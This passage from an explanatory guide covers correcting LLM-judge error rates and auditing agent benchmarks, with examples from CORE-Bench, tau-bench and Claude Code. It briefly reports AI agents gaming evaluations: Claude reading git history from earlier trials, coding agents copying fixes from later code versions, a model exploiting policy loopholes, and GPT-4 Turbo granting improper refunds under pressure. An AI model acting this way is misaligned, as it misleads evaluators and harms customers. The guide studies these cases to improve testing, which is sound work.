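- P (partially correct): the value overlaps with the right one, like an author list that stops after the first name.
- S (substituted): the value comes from a real but wrong source, usually a different paper.
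- F (fabricated): the value has no identifiable source, like an invented DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication).

A person then relabelled 521 of the judge's fields by the same procedure. Some came from this experiment and some from two follow-ups, in which the models also received database records.

| | Person: F | Person: P | Person: S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: F** | 98 | 44 | 16 | 158 |
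| **Judge: P** | 1 | 252 | 12 | 265 |
| **Judge: S** | 13 | 16 | 69 | 98 |
| **Total** | 112 | 312 | 97 | 521 |

The judge and the person agreed on 419 fields, or 80.4%. The judge marked 158 fields as fabricated, and the person marked only 112. The judge's count of fabrications is therefore too high, but this doesn't change the 83.6% accuracy, because F, P and S all count as errors.

### Working back from the judge's flags

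For correcting the count, F is the failure, and P and S together form the other class. The judge caught 98 of the 112 fabricated fields, a TPR of 87.5%. It left 349 of the other 409 unflagged, a TNR of 85.3%.

Now write *p* for the true share of fabricated fields in a batch and *q* for the share that the judge flags. The flags consist of the fabrications it catches and its false alarms:

*q* = TPR × *p* + (1 − TNR) × (1 − *p*)

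Collecting the terms with *p* gives

*q* = (TPR + TNR − 1) × *p* + (1 − TNR)

and solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and originally served to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

*p* = (*q* + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 20% of a new batch of 1,000 fields. The corrected rate is (0.200 + 0.853 − 1) / (0.875 + 0.853 − 1), or about 7%. At that rate, the batch would contain about 73 fabricated fields and 927 others. The judge would catch 64 of the 73 and wrongly flag 136 of the 927, which adds up to the 200 flags. About two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

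The formula gives a negative rate when the judge flags fewer fields than false alarms alone should produce. With a TNR of 85.3%, the judge should flag 14.7% of fields even if none are fabricated. If it flags only 10%, the corrected rate is −6%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how many pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar, set negative results to zero. That is reasonable for a result slightly below zero, but −6% from a large batch more likely means that the judge raises fewer false alarms on that batch than it did on the labelled fields.

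### Subtracting the average excess

Prediction-powered inference needs neither TPR nor TNR. Its simplest form starts from an identity:

true rate = judge's rate − (judge's rate − true rate)

The part in brackets is the judge's average excess, which a team can measure on labelled items. In the citation study it is 158/521 − 112/521, or 8.8 percentage points. Subtracting that from 20% gives about 11% for the new batch. The method also works for numerical scores. If a judge's scores average 0.4 points too high on the labelled items, the team subtracts 0.4 from the batch's average.

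The two methods give 7% and 11% because how much the judge overcounts fabrications depends on how common they are. When they are rarer, it overcounts more, because it has more good fields to flag wrongly and fewer fabrications to miss.

| Share of all fields | Labelled sample | New batch, with the same TPR and TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 21.5% | 7.3% |
| False alarms | 11.5% | 13.6% |
| Missed fabrications | 2.7% | 0.9% |
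| Judge's excess | 8.8 points | 12.7 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge's TPR and TNR carry over to the new batch. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled items represent the batch, so that the excess carries over. The second assumption looks doubtful here, because the judge flagged 30% of the labelled fields and only 20% of the batch, a difference too large to be chance at these sample sizes. The first assumption may also be wrong.

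When a batch resembles the labelled sample, the choice of method matters much less. In the study's main experiment, the judge marked about 28% of the 1,472 fields it judged as fabricated. The two methods correct this to 19% and 20%. Either method lowers the fabrication rate across all fields in the experiment from the reported 1.8% to about 1.2%.

### Which correction to use

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) favour Rogan-Gladen in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* because teams often label a set of examples once and then use it for later batches with different failure rates. In their simulation, true accuracy was 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the labelled data. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, while prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two accuracies differed. But the simulation kept the judge's TPR and TNR constant, as Rogan-Gladen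 assumes.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, favour prediction-powered inference. They prove that with large samples it varies less than Rogan-Gladen if the labelled items are a random sample of the batch and the judge is imperfect but better than chance. They also tested both on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. With 10% of the votes as labels, or about 40 to 50 per comparison, the 90% confidence intervals had these average widths:

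| Method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 76–96 percentage points |
| Simple prediction-powered inference | 35–44 |
| PPI++ | 27–30 |

You can learn almost nothing about which model people prefer from an interval 76 points wide. These judges were poor, with TPR and TNR adding up to between 1.14 and 1.46. Rogan-Gladen divides by that sum minus 1, so at 1.14 it multiplies any error in the flagged rate by about seven.

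PPI++ is a refinement that gives the judge less weight when its verdicts track the human labels poorly:

estimate = human rate on labelled items + λ × (judge's rate on the batch − judge's rate on labelled items)

With λ = 1 this is the simple method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best λ for the citation example is about 0.38, which gives an estimate of 17.5% for the new batch. This is even further from Rogan-Gladen's 7%, because a smaller λ keeps the estimate closer to the 21.5% in the labelled sample. PPI++ is therefore the better choice if the team labels a random part of each batch, but it is risky with reused labels. Rogan-Gladen suits old labels better, though the team still needs some new ones to check that the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

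### Two field types behind most of the disagreement

Rao and Callison-Burch also compared the labels field by field. The judge and the person agreed on all 56 years and on 97% of titles, but on only 2 of 39 entry types and 47 of 76 DOIs. These two fields account for 66 of the 102 disagreements.

The entry type records what kind of publication a reference is, such as "article" or "misc" (miscellaneous). When a model wrote "misc" for a journal article, the judge usually labeled the value fabricated. The person labeled it partially correct, following a guideline that related types count as partial matches. The judge's criteria gave examples for authors, titles, venues, pages, years and DOIs, but none for entry types.

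A paper can have one DOI for its preprint and another for its published version. The judge tended to treat the preprint's DOI as belonging to a different paper and mark it S, while the person marked it P. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute all 29 DOI disagreements to this pattern, but it can explain at most 16, because their table shows only 16 fields in total that the judge marked S and the person marked P. In at least some of the other disagreements, the judge made the opposite mistake of marking P when two DOIs began the same way but led to different papers.

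Leaving out the two field types raises Cohen's kappa:

| Fields included | Number | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 521 | 80.4% | 0.67 |
| Without entry types | 482 | 86.5% | 0.77 |
| Without entry types and DOIs | 406 | 91.1% | 0.84 |

This is a good way to find out what to repair. But leaving out the two worst categories would improve almost any judge's score. The 0.84 covers only seven kinds of field, while the published results include the judge's verdicts on all nine.

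The breakdown also shows that the 7% estimate depends heavily on the mix of fields. Entry types account for 37 of the judge's 60 false alarms. Excluding entry types raises its TNR from 85% to 94% and leaves its TPR at about 87%. If the new batch contained no entry types and the judge still flagged 20%, the Rogan-Gladen estimate would be 17% and prediction-powered inference would give 18%. A TNR measured on one mix of fields can therefore be badly wrong for another, even if the judge and its prompt haven't changed.

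When a fault is this specific, repairing the judge is better than correcting the error rate for it. Code could settle most of those cases with a short list of related entry types, and a database lookup could match many preprint DOIs to the published papers. The team would then need fresh labels to measure the repaired judge.

Both corrections also treat the person's labels as the truth. Arguably, "misc" is the wrong type for a journal article and shouldn't count as partially correct. If those 37 fields counted as fabricated, the true number in the sample would be 149, close to the judge's 158, and the corrections would make a fairly accurate count worse. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to adjust the judge's measured error rates for known human error rates. The adjustment assumes that the human and the judge make mistakes independently on items with the same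 true label, which is unlikely when a vague criterion confuses both.

### The margin of error

A corrected rate needs a confidence interval that reflects both the size of the batch and the number of labels. If a judge catches 36 of 40 failures, its measured TPR is 90%, but its true TPR could plausibly be from 77% to 96%.

Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one formula. Without its small-sample adjustments, the 95% margin for a Rogan-Gladen estimate is

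1.96 × √[ *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/*m*₀ + *p*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ ] / (TPR + TNR − 1)

where *n* is the number of items in the batch, *m*₀ the number of labelled good items and *m*₁ the number of labelled failures. For the 1,000 new fields this gives an interval of roughly 2% to 13% around the estimate of 7%. The corresponding interval for simple prediction-powered inference is about 7% to 15%. Neither interval allows for the chance that the method's main assumption is false.

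Running the judge on more fields helps only a little. Even with an unlimited number of fields, the margin of error on the 7% would shrink only from about 5.6 points to 4.4, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 521 labels.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the TNR. Its plausible range, based on 409 fields, is 82% to 88%, which could move the estimate from 2% to 11%. Moving the TPR from 77% to 96% changes the estimate only from 9% to 7%. When failures are rare, a team that wants to correct a rate should therefore put most of its labels on good outputs. In this example, Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels gives about four good fields for every fabricated one. With 200 labels and unlimited judge verdicts, the margin is 7 points under that rule and 9 with an even split.

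But the team can't simply choose the extra examples by the judge's verdict. If it labelled only fields the judge flagged, the judge would have caught every fabrication in the sample, and the measured TPR would be 100%.

All these intervals treat the fields as independent, but the fields of a single reference often fail together. In the citation study, when the venue was wrong, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time. In their paper on agreement metrics, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a bootstrap that resamples whole items. For citations, that means drawing complete references at random, with repeats allowed, recalculating the rate, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. The peer-review study resampled its 82 papers 10,000 times and also varied the judge's TPR and TNR each time.

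### How many labels a correction needs

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge in this example catches 70% of wrong answers, passes 90% of right ones, and passes 30% of all answers. It would pass 30% even if every answer were wrong, so the corrected accuracy is zero. About half of the interval lies below zero, and the method cuts that half off. If the same judge passed half of all answers, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

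The team could also skip the judge and spend the labels on a random sample of the new batch. Lee and colleagues work out when Rogan-Gladen gives a more precise result than this. For a judge with equal TPR and TNR, unlimited verdicts and many labels, the limits are:

| TPR and TNR | Failure rates at which the correction is more precise |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |

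None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough at any failure rate, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. Many products fail less than 6% of the time on any one failure mode, so direct labelling will often be better for them. In the citation example, 521 new labels on a batch with 7% fabrications would give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, compared with about 4 for simple prediction-powered inference and nearly 6 for Rogan-Gladen. The judge is still useful for finding failures to read.

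If the labels come from the batch itself, the judge can save some of the work. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula that can be rearranged to show how many human labels a team needs:

*n* = *N* × (1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n*\* − *R*²)

Here *N* is the number of items the judge grades, *n*\* is the number of labels the team would need without a judge, and *R*² is the squared correlation between judge and human ratings. Suppose a team would need 200 labels without a judge, and the judge grades 2,000 items. If *R*² is 0.70, the team needs 65 labels. The citation judge's *R*² for fabrications is about 0.42, so the team would need about 120. It would need at least about 115 however many items the judge graded.

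The team has to estimate *R*² from earlier labels, and if the estimate is too high, they will collect too few new ones. Kim also recommends sampling more heavily where the judge is weak. In the citation study, that would mean labelling more entry types and DOIs and fewer years, then weighting the results so that the extra labels don't distort the overall error rate.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests a judge is worth using in this way if *R*² is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. His software, evalstats, requires at least 15 human labels to calculate a correction. Fifteen is a bare minimum, since 15 random outputs from a product that fails 10% of the time would contain one or two failures.

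The correction may also fail to reduce the number of human labels needed. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tried prediction-powered inference on workers' ratings of AI output. The method kept bias small, but its estimates typically varied as much as those from human labels alone, and its intervals were wider at every labelling budget. A team can test this on its own data before relying on the judge to save labels.

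### Comparing two systems

Teams often want to know which of two versions is better, and then a correction can do more harm than good. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was better by 4.8 percentage points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these results:

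| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from one model | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, labels from each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. TPR + TNR − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models made an already wrong result much worse, and the resulting interval excluded the true difference. PPI++ correctly identified the better model, but its interval also missed the true difference.

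A new prompt could have the same effect in a product by changing which mistakes the assistant makes. If a revised citation tool wrote "misc" less often, the judge's false alarms would drop and the tool would seem to fabricate less. Fiedler therefore advises measuring the judge separately on each system before using one set of error rates for both. If the confidence interval for the difference in TPR + TNR − 1 between the systems excludes zero, that is a strong warning against sharing the rates. An interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing them, because on maths questions the shared correction passed this test and still gave a false lead.

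Judge scores need correcting even when they agree well with human ratings. In simulations, Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false discoveries. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". With enough scores, even a small bias towards one version can look statistically significant. He also notes that evaluation tools rarely separate the examples used to tune a judge from those used to check it, as the Honeycomb procedure does. Error rates measured on the tuning examples would make the correction too small.

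### What to report

Fiedler's checklist includes the method of correction, the number and source of the labels, the judge's TPR and TNR, and confidence intervals with the sources of uncertainty they cover. For comparisons between two systems, it also includes whether both share one set of labels and how much the judge's accuracy differs between the systems. When these figures look bad, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

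A team could report that the judge flagged 200 of the 1,000 fields in the new batch of citations, and that the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the share fabricated is 7%, with an interval of 2% to 13%. It should also report the TPR (98 out of 112) and the TNR (349 out of 409), and say that both come from an older sample that may have a different mix of field types. A different mix could raise the estimate to 17%, so the team shouldn't claim that fewer than one field in ten is fabricated until someone has labelled a random sample of the new batch.

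## Anthropic's agent tests: finding faults in the test itself

Correcting a judge's error rate helps only if the test is sound. In a test of a multi-step application, the task may be impossible, or the grader may reject a correct answer. Anthropic found both faults in tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025.

### Trials and clean environments

Anthropic calls a single test a task and each attempt at it a trial. For the order-cancellation agent, a task would consist of the customer's request, a database containing her orders, and the condition that only the jacket order ends up cancelled. The grader checks the database rather than the agent's closing message.

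Each trial needs a fresh copy of that database. If the jacket order is still cancelled from the first trial, an agent that does nothing in the second will pass. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the record of changes to the code) from earlier trials.

Shared hardware can cause the opposite error. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench, tasks running out of memory made results unreliable by up to 13%, according to its system card for Opus 4.5. Doubling the resource limits brought such errors below 1%. A memory shortage can make many trials fail for the same reason, so running more trials doesn't average the error out.

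### pass@k and pass^k

An agent may succeed at a task in one trial and fail in the next. Suppose it succeeds with probability *p* each time, independently of the other trials. Two measures describe what happens over *k* trials:

- pass@k, the chance that at least one trial succeeds: 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
- pass^k, the chance that all of them succeed: *p*^*k*

Anthropic's example is an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. The chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%.

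| Trials | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 42% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 24% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 6% |

pass@k suits a coding tool that can write three versions of a fix and keep one that passes the tests. It doesn't suit the cancellation agent, because the shop can't cancel three orders and keep the right result. If three customers make the same request, pass^3 is the chance that all of them get what they asked for.

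A team can't calculate pass^k from its average success rate. If an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 50% of the time on the others, its average is also 75%, but its pass^3 is 56%. The team has to repeat each task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, use this estimate for a task with *c* successes in *n* trials:

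pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. With six successes in eight trials, there are 56 ways to choose three trials, and 20 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is about 36%. Cubing 6/8 would give about 42%, but that method overestimates pass^3 on average.

Repeated trials also show whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, Opus 4.5 had a pass@1 of 65.3% and a pass@4 of 72.4%. If every task had the same 65.3% chance of success, pass@4 would be nearly 99%. Most of the failures therefore came from tasks that the model failed repeatedly. Those tasks may be broken or too hard for the model.

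### How 42% became 95% on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data. In the hardest version, the agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The benchmark's team first reported that Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's own scaffold, which is the code around a model that lets it call tools and work in steps.

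Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, then ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and told the team about several grading errors. The team spent three days checking his results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025).

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| The team's scaffold, original grading | 42% |
| Claude Code, original grading | 78% |
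| Claude Code, corrected grading | 95% |

So about two-thirds of the improvement came from the scaffold and one-third from repairing the test. The team couldn't explain why the scaffold mattered so much. The older Opus 4.1 did better with the team's scaffold (51%) than with Claude Code (42%). A product team should test its agent with the same scaffold, prompts and tools that its users will get.

One grading fault came from the way the team had allowed for random variation. It had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval. The standard interval for three runs is

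mean ± 4.97 × *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the runs. If they gave 96.1, 96.3 and 96.5, *s* would be 0.2 and the grader would accept anything from about 95.3 to 97.3. But some programs give exactly the same number every time. Then *s* is zero, and the grader accepts only that number. In Anthropic's example, the grader expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12".

Some task descriptions also allowed more than one reading, and the grader accepted only one of them. Another task needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. The team manually marked eight of the agent's rejected answers as correct and removed the task with the missing dataset.

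Few people noticed these faults when the best agents scored around 20%, because those agents failed most tasks for other reasons. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code failed only 10 of the 45 tasks under the original grading, and eight of those failures were grading errors. As agents improve, faults in the test may cause a larger share of their remaining failures.

The 95% can't be compared directly with other agents' scores, because the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a manually checked score only for this run. Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code, for example, remains at its automatic score of 62%. All the corrections were also to answers the grader had rejected, and checking only rejected answers can raise a score but not lower it. To get an unbiased correction, a team would also need to check some of the answers that passed.

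When an agent fails a task in every one of many trials, Anthropic considers the task more likely to be broken than too hard. Somebody has to read the traces or attempt the task to find out which, because repetition alone can't settle it. An agent with a 3% chance of success on each trial would still fail 100 trials in a row about 5% of the time.

### Would two experts give the same verdict?

Anthropic says that two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same pass/fail verdict on a good task. The experts should also be able to pass the task themselves, and the instructions should make clear everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in only one place. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, found tasks that told agents to reach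 a certain score when the graders required a higher one. Models that ignored the stated goal therefore did better than models that followed the instructions and failed.

Opus 4.5 "failed" one task by finding a solution that the benchmark's designers hadn't expected. In τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the model played an airline's service agent. A customer wanted to move his flights by two days, but the policy prohibited changes to basic economy tickets like his. The benchmark's correct answer was to refuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model instead proposed upgrading the ticket first and then moving the flights. The policy allowed this because any passenger could change cabin, and passengers in higher cabins could change their flights. The customer would pay more but get the dates he needed.

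Sources disagree on whether this was a better solution. Anthropic's announcement calls it "insightful (and legitimate)", but the system card describes the same behaviour as exploiting loopholes against the apparent intent of the policy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, considers it acceptable unless the model has instructions to follow the spirit of the rules. An airline might object, since it charges less for these tickets because they are inflexible.

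The task therefore fails the two-expert rule, and the grader wrongly penalized a workaround that the written policy allowed. The airline could accept the workaround or close the loophole. When Anthropic reworded the policy to prohibit changing a flight by any route, the model stopped using the workaround.

Anthropic also corrected this and other faults in the airline tasks and sent the changes to the benchmark's authors. With the corrections, Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, and Sonnet 4.5's from 70.0% to 77.4%. The example shows that a faulty test can hide a difference between two versions of a product, though independent confirmation would help because Anthropic had an interest in the result.

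Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known working answer that passes every grader. It shows that the task is possible and that the grader accepts at least one correct answer. In CORE-Bench, whose team had run every paper's code itself, this check would have missed that the grader rejected a correct number rounded to two decimals, because the team's recorded number would have passed. A better check would include several correct answers in different forms and some wrong ones, such as an empty reply, which the original τ-bench counted as a success on some tasks. Rerunning the reference solution periodically would also catch a dataset that has disappeared.

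### The result, the path and partial credit

Anthropic advises grading an agent's result rather than checking that it called certain tools in a certain order, because agents often find valid routes that the designers didn't think of. The cancellation agent might find the jacket by searching for the customer's name or for Monday's orders, and either is fine if it cancels the right order.

But sometimes a step matters in itself. If an agent gives a refund without verifying the customer's identity, the final database may still look correct. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent requires calls to the tools that verify identity, process a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation. A sensible compromise is to check a step only if skipping it would be a failure even when the result is right.

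Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but can't process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps developers see progress, but the average score can mislead. Suppose version A completes all three steps in half of its conversations and none in the rest, while version B always completes the first two steps and never the third. B has the higher average, 67% against 50%, but none of its customers gets a refund. The team should also report the share of complete successes.

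### Search when needed, and only then

When Anthropic built web search into the Claude.ai chatbot, the model had to search for current information such as the weather but answer questions like "who founded Apple?" from what it already knew. The team therefore tested both kinds of query.

If the test had included only queries that need a search, a model that searched every time would have scored 100%. Developers improving the prompt against that test would have made Claude search for almost everything, and users would have waited for answers it could have given at once. A test with only queries that don't need a search would have rewarded a model that never searched, even though it would have had to guess when users asked about the weather.

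If a test has 50 queries that need a search and 50 that don't, a model that always searches scores 100% on the first half and 0% on the second. Reporting the two rates separately, like reporting a judge's TPR and TNR, shows whether a change has reduced one kind of mistake by increasing the other. Anthropic gives no figures for its own test, but finding a good balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the eval.

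### What logs show that scores hide

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody should trust an agent's score without analysing its logs, which include the instructions, the trace and the grading. They tested this on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, using runs from 13 models:

1. They looked for tasks with a success rate below 5% across all models, and for tasks that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones.
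2. They gave LLM judges the instructions, the log, the agent's submission and the expected answer, but not the grade, and asked whether the agent should have passed.
3. They checked every task by hand.

Half of the tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these 25 tasks raised the models' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

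The average score nearly doubled mostly because the number of tasks halved. An average of 20.8% on 50 tasks is about 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on 25 is 10. The models had almost never passed the removed tasks five times in a row, so removing them left the number of successes nearly unchanged. Removing 25 very hard tasks would have had the same effect as removing 25 broken ones, so the conclusion that these were broken depends on the manual check. Another research team had independently found many of the same faults, which makes that conclusion more credible.

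The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A pass/fail score counts an improper refund the same as an unfinished booking, though the refund may cost the airline much more.

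Reading the logs also makes some successes look worse. Coding agents have passed tests by finding the correct fix in a later version of the code. Kirgis and colleagues argue that how an agent succeeds matters, because a test should predict how the agent will behave in use, and a customer's unsolved bug has no later version to copy from.

Another objection is that using LLM judges to read long logs brings back the problem of unreliable grading. Kirgis and colleagues think that looking for one specific behaviour is easier than doing the agent's job, but they still recommend checking the judge's labels against human labels on a held-out set. How much checking is needed depends on the question. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes a database, but estimating how often it does so requires knowing the judge's error rates.

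The logs can also be wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) re-examines results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which the CORE-Bench team runs. On 41 airline tasks from τ-bench, a general-purpose agent scored 13 percentage points lower than an agent built for the benchmark. But τ-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends, and the general agent often stopped without triggering that. The grader had scored only 51% of the general agent's conversations, and the leaderboard had recorded the rest as failures.

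Liu graded the missing conversations from the saved records, without rerunning any agent. The general agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap closed. Most of the gain came from tasks that required no change to the database, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. But in 23 of the conversations that did require a change, the agent had made the correct one and received no credit.

The stored logs were also wrong. To find the correct final state, the grader carried out the expected actions in the agent's environment, which added them to the agent's own list of actions. This affected 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence, so a reviewer who trusted it would have credited the agent with the grader's actions. Liu recommends publishing the share of trials that the grader scored and labelling each logged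 action with its source. The maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard, but left the old numbers in place.

### Which comes first, the feature or the test

Anthropic recommends eval-driven development, in which a team writes tests for a planned ability before the agent has it, then improves the agent until it passes. Anthropic often builds features hoping models will be able to handle them in a few months. When a new model comes out, the team can run the tests to see which of those features now work. Two engineers can also read the same specification and expect different behaviour in unusual cases, and writing the tests settles these differences early.

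In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) advise against this in most cases. They warn that teams get stuck deciding what to measure and then spend effort on measures that don't affect the product's quality. In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) makes a similar objection to an Anthropic tool that proposes evals before the user has reviewed any conversations.

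In practice, the two sides are closer than this sounds. Anthropic tells teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which is nearly what Husain and Shankar advise. The two sides also seem to have different tests in mind. A team can write a test for whether an agent can move a booking to another date before building the feature, because the result is easy to define and check. But the team would struggle to think of testing whether the agent double-books customers who reschedule until someone had seen it happen. Both sides have products to sell, and neither compares teams that wrote tests first with teams that built first.

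CORE-Bench set its grading rules when no agent was good at its tasks, and the rules didn't allow for the forms that correct answers would take. A test written early for a future ability has the same weakness. Agents may also score 0% on it at first, which Anthropic otherwise considers a sign of a broken task. A reference solution can show that the task is possible, but the team should recheck the grader once agents begin to pass.

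### Claude Code with and without evals

Some developers question whether a product needs formal evals, and many people have shared the claim that Claude Code didn't use them. The idea is plausible for coding tools because the engineers who build them also use them all day and can tell when the output is bad, but developers of an apartment-leasing assistant don't have that advantage.

Anthropic says the claim is true only of Claude Code's early days. The team began with quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. It later added evals, first for narrow qualities, such as concise replies and correct file edits, and then for more complex behaviors, such as writing more code than a task needs.

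Neither evals nor daily use caught everything. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | What the tests showed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | Slightly worse results, much faster replies | Anthropic reversed it after about five weeks because users preferred better answers |
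| Deleting old reasoning after an hour's inactivity | No problem | A bug kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful |
| A limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final replies | No problem in the original evals | A broader set of evals later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the limit |

The evals had detected the loss from the first change, but Anthropic judged that the speed was worth it. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that always starts with a new session would miss it. For some tests, the clean environment therefore has to be a fresh copy of an old, half-finished session.

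The word limit shows why evals should test both sides of a trade-off. It would have scored well on an eval for concise replies, and only a test of coding quality could detect the harm. A 3% drop is also hard to detect. If the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, a team would need about 2,900 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of noticing, far more than a starter set of 20 to 50 tasks provides. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to have more employees use the public version and to roll out changes more gradually when they might reduce quality.

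## Claude's eval builder: letting an AI agent review data and write tests

In 2026 Anthropic also added two commands to Claude Code that help other developers test their own products. `build_eval` writes an eval and helps the developer check its grader. `hill-climb` changes the application to raise its score on the eval. Both come in a plugin called `claude-api`.

Husain and another developer, Isaac Flath, tried the plugin in September 2026 on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. Husain broadly agreed with Anthropic's announcement, which stresses looking at the data and sampling it intelligently. But the plugin had them choose an eval before they looked at any data.

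### Choosing, labelling and grading

Claude listed several possible failures, asked the two to pick one straight away, and recommended testing the rules for transferring calls. They accepted the recommendation because they thought most users would, but they had not read the conversations and didn't know whether transfers were a real problem.

*AI Evals* suggests making the application produce a failure at least once before building an eval for it, to avoid writing evals for hypothetical failures. If the developers can't provoke a bad transfer within an hour, they should probably work on something else. If they can, they have an example that the new eval should mark as a failure.

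Next, Claude put the relevant conversations into Markdown files and asked the two to skim one and report any wrong labels. They had to read long conversations in a text editor and type corrections into a separate chat, so they eventually had Claude build a web page for the review.

Later, Claude showed them how many cases had each label and asked, "Would you have scored any case differently?" Nobody can answer that from totals, because wrong labels can cancel out. If there are 60 passes and 40 failures, ten labels in each group could be wrong and correcting them would not change the totals.

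The resulting eval combined four checks, three in code and one with an LLM judge:

- The assistant asks for confirmation exactly once before transferring the call (LLM judge).
- It says nothing between the caller's consent and the transfer (code).
- It says nothing during or after the transfer (code).
- It doesn't mention the mechanics aloud, for example by saying that it is "triggering" a transfer (code).

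A call passed only if it passed all four. Husain would have preferred one eval per failure, or at least a separate eval for the judge's part. Even the judge's part covers two opposite faults, asking too often and not asking at all. Suppose the assistant asks twice in 10 of 100 calls. A developer tells it to ask less, and it stops asking twice but transfers 10 callers without asking. The score stays at 90%, although the new fault is probably worse.

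Calls that should not end in a transfer passed if no transfer happened. An assistant that never transferred anyone would pass all of them, so the team needs separate pass rates for calls that should end in a transfer and calls that should not, as with Anthropic's web search test.

The plugin was better at finding problems. It found faults in formatting, voice calls and handoffs to people, including some that other automatic tools had missed. Husain called this the strongest performance he had seen from a tool that looks for problems more or less in one go. He doesn't say how many problems it found, missed or wrongly reported, so the trial is better evidence about the workflow than about the plugin's accuracy. He also publishes a rival set of instructions for coding agents.

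Husain decided not to use the plugin for now. Its author said he would update it in response to the criticism, and Husain expected it to change soon. As of 22 November 2026, Husain's blog listed no second review, so the faults may or may not remain.

### How much of error analysis a model can do

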